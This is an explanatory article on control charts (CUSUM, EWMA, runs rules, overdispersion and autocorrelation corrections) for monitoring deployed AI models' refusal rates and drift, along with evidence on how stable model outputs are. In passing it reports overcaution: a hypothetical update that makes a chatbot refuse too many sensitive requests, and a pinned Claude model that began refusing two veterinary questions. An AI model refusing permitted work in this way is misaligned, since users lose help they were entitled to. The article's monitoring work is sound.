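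These are averages, and a runs rule sometimes detects a shift sooner. In the textbook's simulated example, a CUSUM with h = 5 raises an alarm on the fifth point after the shift, while the four-of-five rule would have raised one on the fourth.

### EWMA charts

An EWMA is a weighted average of all the points so far, in which the weights shrink with age:

E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1)

Here x_t is the latest rate and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25, today's rate has a weight of 25%, yesterday's 19% and the day before's 14%. At λ = 1, only the latest point counts and the chart becomes an ordinary Shewhart chart. The limits lie L × sigma × √(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)]) above and below the centre line, where L controls the false-alarm rate.

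For the eight days above, the EWMA starts at 4.0%, so the first value is 0.25 × 3.9 + 0.75 × 4.0 = 3.98%. Setting L = 2.63 gives an in-control ARL of 170. On day 8, the EWMA reaches 4.43%, which exceeds the upper limit of just under 4.40%, so it raises an alarm on the same day as the CUSUM. The EWMA is easier to explain to colleagues than the CUSUM because its value is an estimate of the current refusal rate.

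The next table combines run lengths from SAS and the textbook chapter.

| Chart | In control | Half-sigma shift | One-sigma shift | Two-sigma shift | Three-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma rule | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 368 | 29 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 358 | 68 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.4 | 370 | 58 | 12.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
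| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 465 | 40 | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

A CUSUM and an EWMA with similar settings perform about equally well. An EWMA with λ = 0.4 has the same false-alarm rate as the three-sigma rule and detects every lasting shift in the table at least as fast, although people often recommend Shewhart charts for large shifts. The three-sigma rule is faster only for shifts larger than those in the table. It takes 1.2 points to detect a four-sigma shift, compared with 1.3 for the CUSUM with k = 1.

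### Do runs rules improve a CUSUM or an EWMA?

Runs rules improve a Shewhart chart, so several statisticians have added them to CUSUM and EWMA charts and reported gains. In *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, Sven Knoth, William Woodall and colleagues recomputed some of these results and found no gains.

In 2011, Muhammad Riaz, Nasir Abbas and Ronald Does proposed adding a warning limit to the CUSUM. Their chart raised an alarm if the sum passed the usual threshold, or if two successive sums (in another version, two of three) fell between the warning limit and the threshold. They estimated its run lengths from 5,000 simulated series. Knoth and colleagues used 100 million and found that the published run lengths for small shifts were too short. For one version, the run length after a half-sigma shift was 26.7 points instead of 25.6.

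They then adjusted the thresholds so that every chart had an in-control ARL of 168. The versions with runs rules took between 8.4 and 8.8 points to detect a one-sigma shift, and between 3.4 and 4.0 for a two-sigma shift. The plain CUSUM took 8.4 and 3.3. Some of the modified charts detected very small shifts a fraction of a point sooner, but lowering k from 0.5 to 0.4933 removed that advantage.

A programming error had made the same team's EWMA with a modified two-of-three rule look much better than this. The code left out the lower limit, so the published waits were for a one-sided chart. The team corrected the figures in 2015, and the table gives the corrected ones for λ = 0.1, with an in-control ARL of about 168.

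| Chart | Half-sigma shift | One-sigma shift | Two-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA with two-of-three rule, as published in 2011 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| The same chart, corrected in 2015 | 19.4 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Plain EWMA | 18.8 | 6.1 | 2.2 |

The 2011 paper had compared its charts with many others, but not with the plain EWMA.

Other comparisons were unfair because they gave both charts the same λ. Waiting for two successive EWMA values beyond a limit makes a chart respond less to the newest point, much as a lower λ does. With λ = 0.75 for both, a two-in-a-row EWMA detects a one-sigma shift in 13.1 points and a plain EWMA in 15.9. But a plain EWMA with λ = 0.61 is faster than the two-in-a-row version at every shift tested, and with λ = 0.1 it detects the one-sigma shift in about six points.

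Knoth and colleagues also criticise charts that feed one EWMA into another. These "double" and "triple" EWMAs give some older points more weight than the latest one, which slows detection when a shift comes after a long period in control. In that case, the plain EWMA takes 4.0 points to detect a shift of about 2.2 sigma, the double 6.3 and the triple 8.5. The weighting does little harm if the process has already shifted when monitoring begins.

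Their last objection is that this research aims to detect every shift, however small, as soon as possible. A simple solution is to tune the CUSUM for larger shifts. With k = 1 and h = 2.5, it takes 68 points to detect a half-sigma shift that may not matter, but only about three to detect a two-sigma shift.

### Reasons to keep more than one rule

The run lengths above are for lasting shifts. A short fault gives a CUSUM little to add up. If the sum is at zero, a single day has to be more than 4.5 sigma above average to trigger the chart with h = 4. For the chatbot, that is a refusal rate above 5.8%, compared with 5.2% for the three-sigma rule. The two-in-a-row rule is much worse at this, since it usually misses a one-day fault of any size, but a company worried about botched updates that last a few hours would still want to add a limit on single points to the CUSUM.

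Runs rules can also give a better clue to the cause. A CUSUM alarm gives a change's direction and its approximate start date and size. It can't distinguish a sudden step from a slow slide, and some patterns on Nelson's list hardly affect it, such as fifteen points within one sigma of the centre, which would keep both sums low. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends the Western Electric patterns for Phase I, when an analyst is searching the baseline for causes, and CUSUM or EWMA charts for the monitoring that follows. This division seems sensible because an analyst who is already looking at the data loses little by checking a false lead.

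The company may not know what size of shift to expect either. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 detects half-sigma shifts well but is slow to detect three-sigma ones, and with k = 1 the reverse is true. Running two CUSUMs with different values of k would cover both, as would adding a Shewhart limit to the k = 0.25 chart.

### Combining a Shewhart limit with a CUSUM

James Lucas proposed the combined Shewhart-CUSUM chart in 1982. It is an OR rule that raises an alarm if the running sum passes the threshold h or a single point passes a Shewhart limit.

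The limit for single points has to be wider than usual because both conditions contribute false alarms. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives one false alarm every 465 points on average. Ordinary three-sigma limits give one every 370, so adding them would bring the combined figure down to roughly one every 206 points if the two never signalled together. Limits at 3.5 sigma give only one every 2,149 points, which makes the combined rate 1/465 + 1/2,149, or one false alarm every 382 points. The actual figure is about 391 because a very high point sometimes triggers both conditions.

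In exchange, the average wait after a three-sigma shift falls from 2.6 points to 2.1, and after a four-sigma shift from 2.0 to 1.3. The wait for a one-sigma shift hardly changes. The single-point limit alone also gives the chart a 69% chance of detecting a one-day jump of four sigma. To keep the in-control ARL at 465, the company could raise h to about 5.2, which would add less than half a day to the wait for a one-sigma shift.

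Adding a Shewhart limit to a CUSUM differs from adding runs rules. The limit tests the raw data for a fault that the running sum handles poorly, while a runs rule applied to the sums mostly retests for the lasting shifts that the CUSUM already detects.

Lucas and Ronald Crosier also proposed a way to restart the chart after an alarm. Engineers who think they have fixed the fault can set both sums to h/2 instead of zero, so that the chart reacts quickly if the repair didn't work. With h = 5, this head start reduces the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the in-control ARL falls only from 465 to 430.

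### A CUSUM on AI for breast-cancer detection

In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model that looks for cancer on mammograms, using images from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset, a large US collection. They charted the daily share of examinations that the model called negative, which can be calculated without knowing the diagnoses. After a sudden drift of 1.5 standard deviations, the CUSUM took five days on average to raise an alarm, with 293 days between false alarms.

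In an earlier conference paper, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues describe a similar experiment in more detail. They used 12,800 examinations of women without cancer and a model that had won a public competition. They simulated a clinic with 100 examinations a day and, after 60 days, began passing the images through a filter that removes noise, as a hospital might if it changed its software. The model's specificity, the share of women without cancer it correctly classified as negative, rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. This was a shift of about 1.6 times its daily standard deviation of 2.5 points.

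Across 1,000 simulated series, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 detected the change after 3.1 days on average and had 285 days between false alarms. Raising h to 5 increased the average detection delay to 4.1 days and the time between false alarms to 990 days.

The simulations probably understate the false-alarm rate. For independent, normally distributed points, the in-control ARL at h = 4 is 168, not 285. Each simulated series used 12,000 of the same 12,800 examinations without repeating any, so an unusually high week left fewer negative results for later weeks. That would make long runs of high days rarer than in a real clinic. Each series also began with the sums at zero and lasted only 60 days, which left little time for a false alarm to occur.

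The delay also depends on daily volume. At 40 examinations a day instead of 100, sigma would be about 4.0 points, so the same rise in specificity would be a one-sigma shift. By Siegmund's formula, the average delay at h = 4 would increase from about 4.5 days to 8.5. According to the 2026 abstract, a hospital with about 40 cases a day and suitable settings can expect almost no false alarms in 60 days. But even with an average of one false alarm every 293 days, roughly 18% of 60-day periods would contain at least one.

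Because nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy, the share of negative results works as a substitute for specificity but barely changes when the model misses more cancers. Suppose five women in 1,000 have cancer and the share of those cancers the model detects falls from 80% to 40%. The share of negative results rises by only 0.2 percentage points, or 0.08 sigma at 100 examinations a day, which is too small for any setting of k and h to detect in a useful time.

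Feng and colleagues list a known mean and variance among the assumptions of CUSUM and EWMA charts. An error in the baseline mean affects these charts more than a Shewhart chart, because a CUSUM adds the error again every day. Setting the centre line a quarter of a sigma too low reduces the in-control ARL of the three-sigma rule from 370 to 281, but reduces that of a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 from 465 to 139. With a baseline of 25 independent points, the estimated mean will be off by at least that much, in either direction, about 21% of the time.

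## When the in-control assumptions fail

An error in the centre line is only one reason a chart may give more false alarms than its calculated run length suggests. The calculations also assume that sigma is correct, that successive points are independent and that the model keeps receiving the same kinds of input. Data from a live service often break these assumptions, which affects some alarm rules much more than others.

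### More variation than sampling produces

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) assumes that every request has the same chance of being refused every day. In practice the underlying rate moves a little, because users ask slightly different things from day to day. This extra variation, called overdispersion, matters most when samples are large.

Suppose a service classifies 100,000 answers a day and refuses 2% of them on average, and the underlying rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points from day to day. The binomial formula gives a sigma of 0.044 points, so the three-sigma limits are 0.133 points from the centre. But the true standard deviation of the charted rate is √(0.1² + 0.044²), or 0.109 points. The limits are only 1.2 true standard deviations from the centre, and about 22% of ordinary days fall outside them. If the service sampled 2,400 answers a day, sampling error would be much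 larger than the day-to-day variation, and only about 0.5% of ordinary days would fall outside the limits.

| Rule | Days between false alarms, by the formula | Days between false alarms, with the extra variation |
|---|---|---|
| One beyond 3 sigma | 370 | 4.5 |
| Two in a row beyond 1.78 sigma | 370 | 11 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | about 6 |

The two-in-a-row rule performs slightly better because the extra variation has to push two successive days in the same direction, but none of these charts is usable. An OR rule on several overdispersed checks is even worse. If three independent checks each flag 22% of ordinary days, the OR rule would raise a false alarm on 53% of ordinary days.

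David Laney proposed a simple correction, which *Overdispersion in health care performance data* (Mohammed and Laney, 2006) presents for hospital figures. He converts each day's rate to z, its distance from the average in sigmas, where sigma comes from the usual formula. If sampling error were the only source of variation, the z values would have a standard deviation of 1. Laney estimates their actual standard deviation, σ_z, by dividing the average gap between successive z values by 1.128, which is the average gap between two independent values from a standard normal distribution. The limits are then 3 × sigma × σ_z above and below the average, as the journal's *Corrections* notice confirms.

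In the example σ_z is 2.47, so the limits move out to 0.33 points and false alarms return to about one a year. When σ_z is 1, the corrected chart is identical to the ordinary one, according to *Overdispersion and underdispersion*, a help page for the statistics software Minitab. Laney recommends his charts as a default for this reason, according to the textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*.

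The correction makes small changes harder to detect. If sampling were the only source of variation, the service would detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% in a little over four days on average. With the extra variation and Laney's limits, it takes 54 days. Classifying more answers helps little, since detection would still take 44 days with an unlimited number. To detect the rise much sooner, the service has to find out why the rate moves.

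Some of the variation may also be harmful. For example, one server might be running an outdated version of the model and handling a different share of the traffic each day. If this was already happening during the baseline period, σ_z includes the variation it causes, and the chart treats that variation as normal.

### Correlation between successive points

A news story can affect users' questions for several days, so a day with many refusals is likely to follow another. The simplest model of this is the first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), process:

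Y_t − μ = φ(Y_(t−1) − μ) + ε_t

Y_t is today's rate, μ is the long-run average and ε_t is a new, independent disturbance. The constant φ is the correlation between rates on successive days, and rates k days apart have a correlation of φ^k.

The three-sigma rule still works well when successive points are correlated, provided sigma is the true standard deviation of the charted rate. Each point still has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits. *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* (Wieringa, 1998) cites a proof by Wolfgang Schmid that correlation, if anything, lengthens the in-control ARL. False alarms come in clusters, so the gaps between clusters grow.

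Laney's method estimates sigma from the gaps between successive points. When successive points are positively correlated, these gaps tend to be small, so the estimate is too low. It equals the true sigma multiplied by √(1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between successive points. At φ = 0.5, limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are only 2.1 away, and 3.4% of in-control points fall outside them.

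Autocorrelation causes more false alarms from runs rules even when sigma is right, because the rules' low false-alarm rates come from multiplying the probabilities of separate points, which assumes independence. If the data are independent, two successive points fall beyond three sigma about once in 137,000 pairs. At φ = 0.5, this happens about once in 6,000. The chance that eight given points all fall on one side of the centre line rises from 0.8% to about 7%, and the average wait for a false alarm from that rule falls from 255 points to a little over 40. For the rule of two in a row beyond 1.78 sigma, the average wait falls from 370 points to between 80 and 90.

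*Study of average run lengths for supplementary runs rules* (Alwan, Champ and Maragah, 1994) used simulated AR(1) data to measure the in-control ARL of charts with runs rules. Sigma was estimated in two ways, from the gaps between successive points and from the ordinary standard deviation.

*Run Rules with Autocorrelated Data for Continued Process Verification* (Bower, 2020) reports false-alarm rates for the four rules that Nelson recommended for routine use. In simulations of a billion points each, the share of in-control points that set off a false alarm rose from 0.87% with independent data to 2.30% at a correlation of 0.5. Most of the increase came from the rule about nine points on one side of the center line, whose rate rose from 0.2% to about 1.5%. The rule about alternating points gave fewer false alarms because correlated data alternate less.

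The CUSUM is vulnerable for a similar reason. Correlated deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, so the standard deviation of a long sum is √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) times what it would be if they were independent. When φ = 0.5, this factor is 1.7.

*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory whose temperature readings were correlated. The factory produced 30 samples an hour, so a three-sigma chart should have given a false alarm about once every 12 hours of production. Instead, classical charts would have stopped the line far more often than the factory's own rules did. The researchers considered modelling the correlation but decided against it because the factory wanted simple rules that staff could act on.

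One remedy is to chart less often. With φ = 0.5, points three days apart have a correlation of only 0.125. The two-in-a-row rule would then work almost as calculated, but its average wait of 26 points to detect a one-sigma shift would become 77 days. Skipping points adds much less delay on an hourly chart. *Side-sensitive synthetic and runs-rules charts for monitoring AR(1) processes* (Shongwe, Malela-Majika and colleagues, 2020) combines skipped samples with runs rules that require the unusual points to be on the same side.

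Another option is to chart forecast errors. Each day, the analyst predicts the rate as μ + φ(Y_(t−1) − μ) and plots the actual rate minus the prediction. If the forecasting model is right, these errors are independent while the process is in control, so the usual limits apply.

A chart of forecast errors can be slow to detect a lasting shift because the forecasts soon adapt to it. If the refusal rate rises by one point and φ is 0.5, the first error contains the whole rise. The next day's forecast is half a point higher, so every later error contains only half of the rise (in general, a fraction 1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, a three-sigma chart of the errors takes about 124 days to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for independent data.

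Wieringa found that when the correlation is positive, it is better to keep charting the original rates and adjust the limits until the in-control ARL is 370. At φ = 0.3 or 0.6, this chart detected shifts nearly as fast as one for independent data, but at 0.9 it was much slower. Wieringa also tried adding φ times an EWMA of recent rates back to the forecast errors, which restores most of the lost shift. At φ = 0.9, this version took about 67 points to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, compared with about 220 for plain forecast errors.

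### Limits from a short or faulty baseline

When the binomial formula fails, the analyst has to estimate sigma from the baseline, and a short baseline can give a poor estimate. With 25 independent, normally distributed points, one team in ten will, by chance, underestimate sigma by at least 19%. Their three-sigma limits will be at 2.4 sigma or less, and they will get a false alarm at least every 65 days on average. Another one in ten will, also by chance, overestimate sigma by at least 18%. On average, they will go at least 2,400 days between false alarms, but they will also take at least 174 days to detect a one-sigma shift.

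A baseline of 100 points narrows the range to 154–920 days for the middle 80% of teams. These figures don't account for errors in the centre line, which make false alarms more frequent whether the line is set too high or too low.

Errors in estimated control limits don't average out across charts, because limits that are too narrow add more false alarms than limits that are too wide remove. A team with 100 daily charts, each with limits estimated from 25 points, should expect about 0.7 false alarms a day, instead of the 0.27 it would expect if the limits were exact.

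Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, simulated control charts for AR(1) data, with limits estimated from baselines of 100 or 500 points. The true in-control average run length (ARL) was usually shorter than the intended 370. They propose instead making the limits wide enough that 90% of baselines give an ARL of at least 370.

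The method uses the bootstrap, which generates artificial data from the real data. The analyst estimates φ, shuffles the forecast errors to create 1,000 artificial baselines, and calculates limits from each. The spread of these limits shows how far to widen the real ones. At φ = 0.6 and 100 baseline points, 12.6% of the corrected charts still fell short, close to the intended 10%. When the bootstrap ignored the correlation, 23.2% fell short.

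This protection delays detection considerably when the baseline is short. For independent data, and again ignoring errors in the centre line, a team with 25 points would have to set its limits at about 3.7 estimated sigmas. It would then typically take about 300 days to detect a one-sigma shift. With 100 points, the limits would be at 3.3 and detection would take about 95 days.

A longer baseline is more likely to contain a fault, which makes later faults harder to detect. Take the chatbot with a 4.0% refusal rate and a sigma of 0.4 points. Suppose a bad update raised the rate to 5.2% for ten successive days of a 50-day baseline, and nobody noticed. The baseline average becomes 4.24% and the standard deviation 0.62, which puts the upper limit at 6.1%. If the same fault returns, the chart will take 90 days on average to detect it instead of two.

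Estimating sigma from the differences between successive days helps here, because only two of the 49 differences contain a jump. The upper limit is then 5.5%, and the wait is about five days. Two of the ten bad days would probably fall outside the limits, which might lead the analyst to the bad update. But these narrower limits would be wrong if the data were correlated. Correlated days and a ten-day fault can look alike on a chart, so the analyst has to find out what happened on those days.

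### Weekly cycles and changing requests

Some of the variation from day to day is predictable. Suppose the chatbot refuses 4.2% of requests on weekdays and 3.5% at weekends. The average is still 4.0%, but a chart with the usual limits of 2.8% and 5.2% would give a false alarm about every two months, mostly at weekends. Widening the limits to cover the whole cycle would raise the upper limit to 5.5%. The chart would then have only a 2% chance each day of detecting a weekend fault that raised the rate from 3.5% to 4.7%, a three-sigma shift from the weekend average.

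The company can instead subtract the expected rate for that day of the week and chart the difference, measured in sigmas. Runs rules and CUSUMs can then continue from Friday to Saturday. But each day of the week needs its own baseline, and collecting 25 Sundays takes about six months.

Changes in what users ask for are harder to predict, but the company can measure them. A stratified chart tracks each group of requests separately. In the earlier example, where a growing share of sensitive requests raised the overall refusal rate, the separate rates would stay at 2% for routine requests and 42% for sensitive ones. If the vendor instead made the model refuse 66% of sensitive requests, the chart for those requests would rise by more than five sigma, even with only 120 of them a day, while the overall chart would rise by three sigma.

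With many groups, the charts form a large OR rule. Feng and colleagues warn in their paper on feedback loops that monitoring each subgroup requires a correction for the number of tests, and perhaps more data before a model is deployed. A company that wants one chart can weight each group's rate by the group's baseline share. With weights of 95% and 5%, a change in the mix alone leaves the weighted rate at 4.0%.

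The risk-adjusted CUSUM allows every request to have its own expected rate. Stefan Steiner and colleagues introduced it in 2000 to monitor deaths after surgery, where some patients are much more ill than others. A statistical model fitted to the baseline gives p_t, the chance that the chatbot refuses request t. The chart looks for a fault that multiplies the odds of refusal by a chosen factor R. After each answer, y_t is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the sum changes by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is under the fault:

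W_t = y_t ln R − ln(1 − p_t + R p_t)

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

Analysts usually set the alarm threshold, h, by simulation. With R = 2, the changes are:

| Request | Expected chance of refusal | Change after a refusal | Change after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| Sensitive | 42% | +0.34 | −0.35 |

Refusing a routine request is more surprising than refusing a sensitive one, so it adds about twice as much to the sum. In control, the average change in the sum is negative for both kinds of request, so a growing share of sensitive requests doesn't push it upwards. That growth may still change the false-alarm rate, because the threshold h depends on the mix of requests.

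These methods correct only for what the company records. If users' questions within the sensitive category become more dangerous, the chatbot should refuse more of them, and every chart here would register the increase as a change in the model. The program that sorts requests can also drift. If it starts labelling harmless requests as sensitive, the refusal rate in that category falls even though the model hasn't changed.

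Adjustment can also remove part of a real fault. If an update makes the chatbot too strict, users may rephrase each refused question several times. The fault then raises the share of sensitive requests, but the adjustment treats that rise as an outside change. Feng and colleagues list similar problems in hospitals. For example, clinicians may consult a model only for difficult cases, or a hospital may be more likely to readmit patients because the model had rated them high-risk. Adjusting for patients' age and illness would not correct the second problem.

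### Guarantees for p-value charts

*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) derives limits on false alarms that hold under any correlation between points. The chart plots a p-value for each day. A p-value is valid if, while the process is in control, the probability that it is α or lower is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. The chart raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a chosen α. If the monitored number is normally distributed and α is 0.0027, this is the three-sigma rule.

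The proof is short. The probability of at least one false alarm in the first m days can't exceed the sum of the daily probabilities, which is at most mα. The probability that the first alarm comes on day m or later is therefore at least 1 − (m − 1)α. Adding these probabilities over all m for which they are positive gives

ARL ≥ (1 + 1/α)/2

For α = 0.0027, the ARL is at least 186 days, about half the usual 370. An artificial example shows why the guarantee is this low. If a chart gives a false alarm exactly every 370 days, starting from a random point in the cycle, the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 1/370, but the average wait for the first one is 185.5 days.

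The bound improves to 1/α under the stronger condition that the chance of a false alarm tomorrow is at most α *whatever has happened so far*. Independent p-values meet this condition, but correlated ones may not.

Nguyen and Wang also bound the average time to the kth false alarm, which is useful to a team that can tolerate a few false alarms a year or that acts only after several. This average is at least (1 + k/α)/2 under any dependence and at least k/α under the stronger condition. With α = 0.01, the fifth false alarm comes after at least 250.5 points on average, or 500 under the stronger condition.

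To guarantee an ARL of 370 under any dependence, a team needs α = 1/739, or about 0.00135. For a normal distribution with known sigma, this widens the limits from 3.0 to 3.2 sigma. With independent data, the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift would rise from 44 days to about 73. The extra delay seems reasonable for protection against correlation that the team can't measure well.

In simulations of AR(1) data with φ = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the first false alarm came after 120 points on average, well above the guaranteed 50.5. Nguyen and Wang also built a chart that meets the stronger condition even when φ is unknown, by calculating the p-value for every possible φ and keeping the largest. Its first false alarm came after 280 points, against a guaranteed 100. But this p-value is small only when today's point is much further from the centre than yesterday's. If a fault puts two successive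 days exactly four sigma high, the second day's p-value is 1. Like a chart of forecast errors, this chart has a good chance of detecting a lasting fault only on the fault's first day.

The guarantee doesn't cover the standard runs rules. It allows any dependence *between* p-values, but each p-value must be valid. The 1-in-128 chance of eight points on one side assumes that those eight points are independent, so at φ = 0.5 it isn't a valid p-value. *Distribution-Free Runs-Based Control Charts* (Wu, 2018) gives runs rules with an in-control ARL of exactly 1/α for any continuous distribution. These rules assume that, once the number of high points is known, every order of high and low points is equally likely, which is also false when the points are correlated.

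Charts that compare every new sample with the same baseline may not meet the stronger condition, because a baseline that happens to be unrepresentative affects every later p-value. Nguyen and Wang at one point list these charts among those that meet the condition, but later correctly note that they may not.

The average run length can also hide the effect of an unlucky baseline. In their simplest example, the baseline is a single observation with a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.01. The first false alarm came after 1,206 points on average, over 20 times the guarantee. But the expected wait is about 3,700 points if the baseline observation equals the true mean, and only 20 if it is two standard deviations away. Weiß and colleagues' target protects an individual team better, because it limits the share of baselines that give a short run length.

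Valid p-values also require a correct description of ordinary variation within each day's sample. Nguyen and Wang assume that the observations in a sample are independent and come from one distribution. At the service with 100,000 answers a day, p-values from the binomial formula would be 0.0027 or lower on 22% of ordinary days, so the guarantee would not apply. Xie doubts that even the weaker assumption of exchangeability, that every order of the observations is equally likely, holds for deployed language models. It is hard to justify when users adapt to earlier answers and the system's search sources change.

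A team can avoid the binomial formula by treating each day as one observation and ranking it against the baseline days. If r of N baseline days were at least as unusual as today, the p-value is (r + 1)/(N + 1). The p-value is valid for any distribution, provided today is exchangeable with the baseline days. But its smallest possible value is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 1/739 takes at least 738 baseline days. The company would have to keep the same model and the same kinds of users for just over two years before the chart could raise an alarm.

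## How stable the outputs of deployed models have proved

A baseline of 738 days, or even 25, is useful only if the output distribution would stay the same for that long if no fault occurred. That requires an unchanged model to give a steady mix of answers to the same prompt, the vendor to keep serving the same model, and people to keep using it in much the same way.

### An unchanged model and an unchanged prompt

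A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

Language models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes an experiment in which a large open-weight model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

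Rounding can give two identical requests slightly different token probabilities, even though the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes, which depend on how busy the server is.

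These differences matter mainly when two tokens are close competitors. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models 50 times on each test prompt, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. Most token probabilities hardly changed. The variation was much larger for tokens with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and it grew with batch size. If only two tokens compete and their scores differ by d, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and a small error in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times that error. An error of 0.04 therefore changes a 50% probability by one percentage point, but a 99% probability by only 0.04 percentage points.

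Software can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for serving models. A company that rents access to a model depends on its vendor to turn on such an option.

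### Random answers with steady proportions

A control chart can be used even when answers vary, as long as the proportions of different answers stay steady. If 0.8% of answers normally contain "New York City", a team that sends the prompt 1,000 times a day should expect about eight such answers a day, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A day with 20 would be more than four standard deviations above the average.

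Charting is harder if the proportions vary with server load. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63, with no significant trend over the three months.

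They did find cycles, which they attribute to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. They estimate that the cycles accounted for 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the score by 0.139 from peak to trough. They suggest that vendors may switch to cheaper processing at busy times, but they had no data from the servers.

The evidence for cycles is weaker than the evidence against a trend. The spacing of the reported peaks implies almost 90 separate frequencies. If the 95% significance threshold applies to each frequency separately, about four would pass it by chance, and the study found six. None of the six had a period of 24 hours, but some fell on either side of it, which a daily cycle that changes over the week could produce.

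If the cycles are real, they matter more on charts with large samples. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average of ten answers has a sampling sigma of 0.08, and the whole cycle spans less than two sigma. An average of 1,000 answers has a sampling sigma of 0.008, and the same cycle spans 17 sigma. The team can reduce this overdispersion by sending probes at the same hours every day and using a baseline of whole weeks.

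### Does a pinned version stay the same?

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from several months apart and found large changes in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Their study drew attention to drift in commercial models, but it compared explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). It therefore shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but not whether a version stays the same between updates.

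Many vendors now offer pinned versions of their models, which they promise not to alter. The evidence on whether these versions behave the same over time is mixed. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) reports results for a pinned version of GPT-5.4 on the same 164 programming tasks in April–May and in August. The success rate was 93% the first time and 92% the second. Results changed on only four tasks, one for the better and three for the worse, but the confidence interval allows for a fall in the success rate of up to four percentage points.

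*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the outputs of a model from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 generation changed, although the company promises not to update the model's weights under an existing name. One component of the model's bias in yes-or-no moral judgments halved, while a related component stayed the same. The model also began refusing two veterinary questions. The paper attributes these changes to the software that serves the model, including the policy for when the model reasons before answering. The model reasoned first in 59% of runs in June, and in every run under the settings that the researchers later used to recover the earlier behaviour.

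Other changes are abrupt. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same predictions about materials for 18 months. In one case the prediction error shifted sharply in a single day, which the paper attributes to a change at OpenAI on November 20, 2024. Some changes are mistakes. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with modified instructions three times, and xAI blamed employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Server faults also degraded Anthropic's Claude that year.

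A model's overall score can stay the same after an update even though its individual answers change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Google's Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly both before and after an update, but not the same seven. Some of this change may have been chance, because there were so few tasks and the model's answers are partly random. A team that runs probes could still chart the number of individual answers that differ from the baseline alongside the total score.

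### Tracking log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues followed many more models with a very cheap probe. They sent each endpoint (the address through which a vendor serves a particular model) the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some vendors also return the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These logarithms vary slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages from two sets of N requests.

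For each token i, let a_i be its average log-probability in one set and b_i its average in the other. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. With n different tokens in total, the test statistic is

S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|)/n

For example, if three tokens have averages of −0.2, −2.0 and −5.0 in one set and −0.3, −1.6 and −5.7 in the other, S is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4. An S of 1 means the typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. Rare tokens count as much as likely ones, so S can be large even if users would notice no difference.

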